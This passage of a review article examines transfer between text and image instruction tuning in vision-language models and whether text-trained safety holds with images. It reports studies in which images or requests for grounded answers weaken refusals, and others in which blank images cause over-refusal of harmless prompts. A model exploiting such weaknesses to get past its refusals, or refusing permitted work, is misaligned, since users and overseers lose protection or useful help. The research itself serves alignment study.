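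The 57% figure overstates how well text-only tuning worked, because image-only tuning worked unusually badly for the larger model. That model started 7 points above the smaller one but ended with a lower image average. Compared with each model's best mixture, text-only tuning produced 26% of the gain in the smaller model and 23% in the larger.

Even these gains may have little to do with images. On POPE and MME, the two yes-or-no benchmarks, the untuned models gave the same answer every time, which scored 700 out of 2,800 points on MME. If text tuning merely taught a model to answer "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, its MME score could rise a lot. An increase from 700 to about 1,310 would account for the smaller model's entire gain, and that model scored 1,294 when tuned on the mixture with 6% text. Tu and colleagues report only averages for the models tuned on text alone, so readers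 cannot tell which benchmarks improved.

A similar doubt applies to ScienceQA, because GPT-4 had done well on it without the pictures. A model could improve its score just by making better use of its knowledge.

The size of the transfer also depended on how the team trained the connector. When they used higher-quality captions for that stage, the image average after text-only tuning rose from 46.95 to 50.20 for the smaller model but fell from 52.55 to 50.76 for the larger one. That drop is more than half of the larger model's original gain from text tuning. Such a small gain might not reappear in a slightly different setup.

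Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and one way of training the connector, and that they did not test captioning or reading text in images. Reading text depends heavily on perception, which tuning on text is least likely to improve. A broader set of image tests would probably show less transfer.

### Fewer tasks, with mixed effects

Text-only studies had found that performance on new tasks rises log-linearly with the number of training tasks. Tu and colleagues checked whether variety also helps in their mixture with 75% text. They removed some of the tasks and kept the total number of examples the same. These are the results for the smaller model:

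| Share of tasks kept | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.50 | 59.13 |
| 75% | 65.68 | 55.71 |
| 50% | 65.98 | 55.73 |
| 25% | 66.35 | 56.79 |

On text, more variety made the model slightly worse. The score fell by almost 2 points from the smallest set of tasks to the full set, which contains four times as many. A log-linear trend would have predicted two equal gains, one for each doubling. Tu and colleagues suggest that some tasks are less useful and that too much variety dilutes the good ones. All the text also came from a single source, which Longpre and colleagues had pointed out as a risk.

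The tests also differ. The earlier curve for Super-NaturalInstructions came from tasks laid out like the training tasks and scored by word overlap. The text benchmarks here are multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, for which a few hundred tasks may be enough practice.

On images, the model trained on the full set of tasks scored at least 2 points higher than the others, which is some evidence that a variety of training tasks helps. But the model trained on the fewest tasks scored higher than those trained on half or three quarters of the full set, so which tasks the team removed may have mattered as much as how many.

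### Text instructions combined with captions

A model tuned only on text gets no further training on images after its connector is trained. ViFT, the method in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), adds such training by using image captions alongside text instructions, but it uses no questions about images. Its backbone is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned on text. Many of the text instructions come from FLAN, with new answers written by a larger Qwen model. ViFT uses about 2.7 million training examples in total.

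The two skills did not combine by themselves. Given a picture and a question together, the trained model mostly described the picture, whatever the question was. In one case, the question was how many objects would be left after removing the small cyan cubes and the large yellow rubber ones. The model listed the cubes and cylinders with their colours and positions. Given the same question without the picture, it attempted a solution using made-up numbers.

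This is an exception to the simple account of transfer. The backbone could follow instructions and the model could describe images, but the model ignored the instruction when the input included an image. This was probably because every image in the training data came with a request for a description. Models trained on a single game with fixed instructions had also ignored instructions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues fixed the problem when the model generates its answer. They run the model on the question $q$ with the image $v$, and again without it, and record the internal activations at the question's tokens. They then replace the activations with a weighted sum:

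$$h'(v, q) = \alpha\, h(v, q) + \beta\, h(q).$$

The activations $h(v, q)$ contain information from the picture. The activations $h(q)$ come from text alone and push the model towards answering the question. The team set $\alpha$ to 1, and $\beta$ to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.15 for open-ended questions. They changed only the upper half of the backbone's layers. With $\beta$ at 0 the model went back to writing captions, and at 0.4 it produced random strings.

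The next table compares ViFT with two leading open models of similar size. MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision test mathematical reasoning about diagrams and other images.

| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 58.9 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.3 | 31.0 | 18.1 | 81.0 |
| ViFT | 49.2 | 34.8 | 24.0 | 82.2 |
| ViFT without text instructions | 43.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
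| ViFT without combined activations | 46.1 | – | – | 59.1 |
| ViFT with 200,000 simple visual questions added | 55.4 | 35.4 | 20.5 | – |

ViFT did better than both rivals on three of the four tests, with less than a third of LLaVA-OneVision's training data. Its lead in mathematics may be partly due to its backbone, which is newer than the Qwen2-7B in Qwen2-VL. The lead also depends on which layers are used, since combining the activations in every layer gave only 16.4 on MathVision, below both rivals. ViFT uses the upper half of the layers because that choice gave the best results on these same benchmarks, so its MathVision score is probably a little too high.

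Text instructions matter to ViFT's results on images. Removing them from training lowered its score by 5.3 points on MathVista and 16.5 on LLaVA-Bench. But the backbone could already follow instructions before this training, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the text as preserving that ability while the model learns from captions. This is a weaker claim than saying text instructions teach a model new skills with images.

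Adding 200,000 simple visual questions raised the model's MathVista score by 6.2 points and lowered its MathVision score by 3.5. The team suggests that these questions taught the model useful visual details, but that their short answers interfered with its tendency to reason at length.

### Starting from an instruction-tuned backbone

Most developers instead start from a language model that already follows instructions. Tu and colleagues measured the benefit by repeating their 75% text experiment with Meta's instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The text average rose from 64.50 to 67.74 and the image average from 59.13 to 60.98.

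The improvement on images is small, but the comparison is fairly well controlled because the two backbones have the same architecture. Tu and colleagues suggest that the tuned version has already adapted to the format of instructions. It had also received far more instruction tuning than their 186,000 examples could provide, so the gain may come from the amount of training as well as its timing.

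BLIP-2 has versions built on FlanT5, which is instruction-tuned, and on OPT, which is not, but comparing them is less useful because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

The benefit of starting with an instruction-tuned backbone should also depend on whether developers train the backbone during visual tuning. BLIP-2 keeps its backbone frozen, so an untuned one cannot learn to follow instructions. In designs like LLaVA's, developers do train the backbone, so it can learn then. Han and colleagues relied on this when they started from untuned backbones and included about 1.5 million text-only instructions in the tuning data. Experiments on frozen and trainable backbones could therefore reach different conclusions about the value of earlier instruction tuning without contradicting each other.

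### What tuning on images does to text abilities

Text-only tuning raised the average image score of both of Tu and colleagues' models, while image-only tuning lowered the average text score by 3.7 points in the smaller model and 3.4 points in the larger.

These averages can hide larger losses on individual tests. When the smaller model trained on 94% images, its score on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday stories, fell from 67.77 to 47.57. Its text average barely changed because its MMLU score rose from 24.09 to 44.65. The untuned MMLU score is near chance, so much of that rise probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. With 75% text in the mixture, the CosmosQA score fell only to 64.76.

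Visual tuning can also make a model worse at following instructions. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, used LLaVA-1.5's design to build models from two instruction-tuned language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested the resulting models on text classification, with instructions that specified which word to output for each class. Some labels were natural, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Others were meaningless ("foo" and "bar") or reversed, so that a favourable review should be labelled "negative".

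Their measure penalises extra words. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that belong to the required answer, recall $R$ is the share of the required answer that the model produced, and the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In one example, the instruction allowed only "positive" or "negative", and the backbone correctly answered "positive". After visual tuning, its judgement was still right, but it answered, "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". The scoring program ignores "the", which leaves six words, only one of which matches the correct answer. Precision is therefore 1/6, recall is 1 and the score is 0.29.

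Scores fell markedly after training on LLaVA's 150,000 visual instructions. To find out why, the team built four small training sets from the same 5,000 pictures. Two sets contained the pictures, and the other two replaced them with captions. In each pair, only one set included instructions about the answer's format, such as writing in lower case.

Fine-tuning on data that never asks for a particular format is a more general cause of the decline than images, since models trained with format instructions did better whether or not the data contained images. The instructions did not fully prevent the decline, though. Scores fell in every case except one, Llama 2-Chat trained on captions with format instructions.

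Adding the 5,000 pictures with format instructions to the LLaVA data, where they made up about 3% of the total, raised scores for both backbones and recovered much of the lost performance. Recall hardly changed for the model based on Llama 3.1, going from 66.9% to 67.4%, so this model had already been giving the right label about as often but surrounding it with other words. Recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8% for the model based on Llama 2, so that model also became better at choosing the label.

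The addition did little harm to open-ended answers about images. On LLaVA-Bench, the Llama 2 version's score fell from 50.4 to 49.4, while the Llama 3.1 version's rose from 45.4 to 49.0. Shiono and colleagues note that agreement with a required label is a limited measure of instruction following. Their remedy resembles the requests for short answers in LLaVA-1.5's training data.

A more drastic option is to leave out visual instruction tuning. *Mage-VL* (2026) describes a model that trains on written mathematics and code at this stage instead, then moves to reinforcement learning on tasks with images. The idea came from another model, Kimi 2.5. The paper reports that the change improved results across 24 image benchmarks, with an average of 54.28%.

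They hypothesise that visual instruction tuning makes a model forget how to reason in text and so limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Higher scores on images fit this explanation, but the mathematics and code may simply have prepared the model better for reasoning tasks. The model also trained on images during reinforcement learning, so its results do not show what text instructions alone could achieve.

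## Does alignment learned from text hold when the input includes an image?

Models trained on text to refuse harmful requests mostly still refuse when the request is stated plainly in words, with or without a picture, but they do so less reliably when only the picture reveals the harm. Text training cannot teach a model to describe pictures truthfully. The evidence that users prefer a tuned vision-language model's answers still comes largely from GPT-4's ratings.

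A model's success on one of these measures is weak evidence that it will succeed on the others. For example, a VLM might refuse every dangerous request but still describe a dog that isn't in the photograph.

### Refusals before and after visual tuning

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave VLMs and the language models they were built from the same written requests with no image, so any difference comes from visual tuning. AdvBench contains harmful requests, while XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. A program counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. The table shows the percentage of requests answered.

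| Language model → VLM | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (XSTest) | Harmless (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 | 3.3 → 6.5 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4 → 2.1 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0 → 19.0 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

Visual tuning made all three models answer more questions, both harmful and harmless. The smaller LLaVA's answer rate on XSTest rose by 17 points for each kind. This looks more like a general shift towards compliance than a loss of the ability to recognise harm.

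One explanation is that visual tuning erodes the earlier safety training, as further fine-tuning can do in text models. LLaVA's tuning data also contained harmful examples. A classifier flagged 247, and retraining without them lowered the share of harmful XSTest questions that the smaller model answered from 26.5% to 22.5%, and the larger model's share from 10.0% to 6.5%. XSTest has only 200 harmful questions, so the larger model answered seven fewer.

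*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) also found that safety declines even when the visual training data is safe. It recommends merging model weights, which resembles the parameter averaging that reduced the alignment tax in text models.

### What adding a picture changes

Another explanation is that adding an image moves the model's internal representations outside the range that safety training covered. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that inputs with images produce different representations from text alone. Adjusting these representations while the model answers restored much of the backbone's safety without retraining, so at least some of the safety training must have survived visual tuning.

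*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) measured the direction of the change. Write $m$ for the shift in activations when an image is added and $s$ for the shift from unsafe to safe requests. Their similarity is

$$\cos(m, s) = \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert m \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the two shifts point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Models complied with harmful requests more often when the similarity was higher, which suggests that an image can make a harmful request resemble a safe one inside the model.

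Some recent models react in the opposite way. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to 100 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and counted refusals:

| Model | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

The blank image hardly affected refusals of ordinary prompts in three of these models. It also reduced harmful replies to harmful prompts by 5 to 18 points, so the extra caution had some benefit. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar increase in refusals, which rules out a company's external filter as the only cause. Input length didn't explain the increase either, because Qwen refused 86% of the prompts with the largest blank image but 54% with the same amount of filler text, the same rate as with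 no addition.

Three other open models showed no effect. An image can therefore raise the threshold for refusal, lower it, or leave it unchanged, depending on the model. These results are compatible with poor coverage in safety training, but not with the idea that images always make requests seem safer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten VLMs with several combinations of request and image. The neutral request in the last column asks for the steps needed to perform the activity shown. These are the refusal rates for five of the models, in per cent:

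| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful image | Neutral request, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. The first two columns support this, since adding a harmful image usually changed little. But four of the ten models refused more than 88% of the neutral requests, so some recent VLMs respond to harm that appears only in the picture. The study doesn't establish whether they learned this from text or from safety training with images.

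Ordinary requests test alignment less severely than deliberate attacks do. Researchers have repeatedly found images that make vision-language models comply with requests that their underlying language models would refuse.

### When text-only safety training is enough

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that safety training on text might protect against harmful image inputs too, because every input passes through the language model. They trained only that part of LLaVA, using only text, with a method called textual unlearning. Its loss is

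$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term makes harmful answers less probable, the second makes refusals more probable, and the third keeps answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The share of LLaVA-1.5's replies that were harmful fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of harmful requests with images, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Training took about two hours, compared with about 14 for the versions trained on images.

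Zong and colleagues had found much less transfer. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on text-only safety examples and tested it on VLGuard, their own set of images and instructions. The model still answered 85.1% of harmful instructions about harmless pictures, down from 87.5%. On harmful pictures the rate fell from 72.6% to 56.6%, a moderate improvement that the paper describes as a failure. Training on VLGuard's 2,000 images lowered both rates below 1%.

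In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest that text-only training succeeds because the written request in many benchmarks already reveals what is dangerous about the picture. They had a classifier judge each request in four benchmarks with and without its image. In each benchmark, less than 1% of the items were harmful only with the image, so a model could refuse nearly all the harmful items without using the pictures.

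They then built a benchmark that pairs 2,241 images with innocuous questions. One picture shows drugs and syringes, and its question is about getting fast results with "this equipment". The scores are the percentage of replies that refuse or give a suitable warning.

| Model | Before safety training | After text-only SFT | After SFT with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
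| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Training with images worked better than text-only training for all three models. On VLSafe, an older benchmark whose questions reveal the harm, text-only training had done slightly better for the smaller LLaVA (99.6% against 96.0%).

The result for Qwen2-VL is more favourable to text-only training than Hu and colleagues suggest. Such training produced 83% of the gain from training with images, even though the harm was not apparent from the questions. A stronger VLM may be able to apply a rule learned from text once it has recognised what the picture shows. The safety score alone cannot rule out the simpler explanation that training made Qwen more cautious about everything.

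Leakage doesn't fully explain the results on VLGuard either. Text-only training helped least when the written instruction was harmful and the picture was not, the case where it should have helped most. The instructions refer to the pictures, so the words alone may not have seemed dangerous. The training data and scoring methods also differed between the studies.

Training that reduces harmful answers can also make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues found that their unlearned LLaVA repeated itself and scored zero on MME and MM-Vet, while their text-only SFT did far less damage. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, reported that unlearning left LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary visual questions unchanged.

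VLGuard training had a different drawback. When Zong and colleagues used it alone, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to about 81%, whether or not those examples contained images, so text data can help correct excessive refusals caused by training on images.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found a similar trade-off without retraining. It derived a refusal direction from text and added it to the activations of vision-language models, which then refused more unsafe image inputs but also more safe ones.

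Changing the form of the answer can also weaken refusals. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests for a written answer with matching requests for a point or box on the image. Across five VLMs, average refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes, depending on the type of harm. Fine-tuning two models to refuse such requests raised their refusal rates by 64 to 85 percentage points on a type of harm left out of training, so refusals learned in the new form evidently transfer well to new subjects.

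### Truthfulness about the picture

Object hallucination occurs when a model describes an object that isn't in the image. Training on text alone cannot penalise this error because, without the image, neither a loss function nor a human judge can detect that "A dog is asleep on the sofa" is false. The closest equivalent in InstructGPT's evaluation is made-up information in a summary. A model that has learned from text to say only what its input supports might do the same with images, but it must still perceive them correctly.

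Visual instruction tuning may teach models to guess, because some training answers mention details the model cannot make out. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, as do LLaVA-1.5's developers. Reinforcement learning could help because it scores the model's own answers, but only if the reward model can recognise the mistakes.

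### Adapting RLHF to images

Sun and colleagues followed InstructGPT's three steps to train LLaVA-RLHF. They first fine-tuned LLaVA on conversations generated by GPT-4 and human-labelled image datasets. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, at a cost of $3,000. They had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and use helpfulness only to break ties, whereas InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when labelling training data. The team kept InstructGPT's pairwise loss and PPO with a KL penalty.

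The reward model started from a fine-tuned LLaVA, so it had similar weaknesses in perception and sometimes missed hallucinations. The team therefore gave it five human-written captions for each ordinary photograph. If an answer mentions a dog and no caption does, the reward model can notice the mismatch by comparing the two texts. The model being trained receives only the image and the question. For some questions the team also penalised wrong answers directly, and it penalised length because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

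The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 scores each response using a human-written answer and a list of the objects in the image.

| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
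| SFT, then RLHF with captions and penalties | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7 points without improving the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though they were no more accurate. Telling the crowdworkers to put honesty first was not enough, because the reward model also had to be able to check the facts. The captions probably helped, but the team added them together with the penalties, so the table doesn't isolate their effect.

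The gain in truthfulness is smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines, but the improvement over the SFT model was only about 15%. On POPE, which directly tests for object hallucination, the score fell slightly. It had risen from 76.0 to 82.7 earlier, when the team added the human-labelled datasets to LLaVA's fine-tuning data.

In one example, models were shown a motorcycle with no rider and asked the gender of the person riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the SFT model answered that it was a man. LLaVA-RLHF did better by noting that the motorcycle was parked, but it still said the rider could be a man or a woman. InstructGPT had similar trouble with false premises and also hedged too much.

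### InstructGPT's findings and their image counterparts

Some results with image inputs partly resemble InstructGPT's preference gains. LLaVA-RLHF scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, but GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, collected much more human data, 120,000 annotated comparisons. They report that a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety after training on these comparisons with their new algorithm. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) notes that such data is expensive because annotators must judge how the text and image relate, and that few good multimodal reward models are publicly available.

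Training reduced fabrication with image inputs as well as with text. Reinforcement learning with captions and penalties raised LLaVA-RLHF's score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark. In InstructGPT, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced fabrication on closed-domain tasks, and reinforcement learning partly reversed that improvement.

A mild alignment tax reappears in LLaVA-RLHF, whose MMBench score was 0.7 points below the SFT model's at 7 billion parameters but 2.6 points above it at 13 billion. This resembles Anthropic's results for text models, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

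LLaVA-RLHF's main results don't include a test like OpenAI's with a separate group of contractors. The nearest evidence is from Zong and colleagues, who asked three people to compare LLaVA's answers from before and after safety training without knowing which were which. The judges preferred the new answers at least 90% of the time on harmful inputs and about half the time on harmless ones. They had not written the training answers (GPT-4 had), but they saw only 30 examples of each kind, and the model had not been trained on human preferences.

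LLaVA-RLHF has no equivalent of InstructGPT's real customer prompts either. Its training questions came from GPT-4 and existing datasets, and researchers wrote the MMHal-Bench questions to make LLaVA fail. LLaVA-RLHF's results are therefore weak evidence of how well it does what people want when they upload their own pictures.
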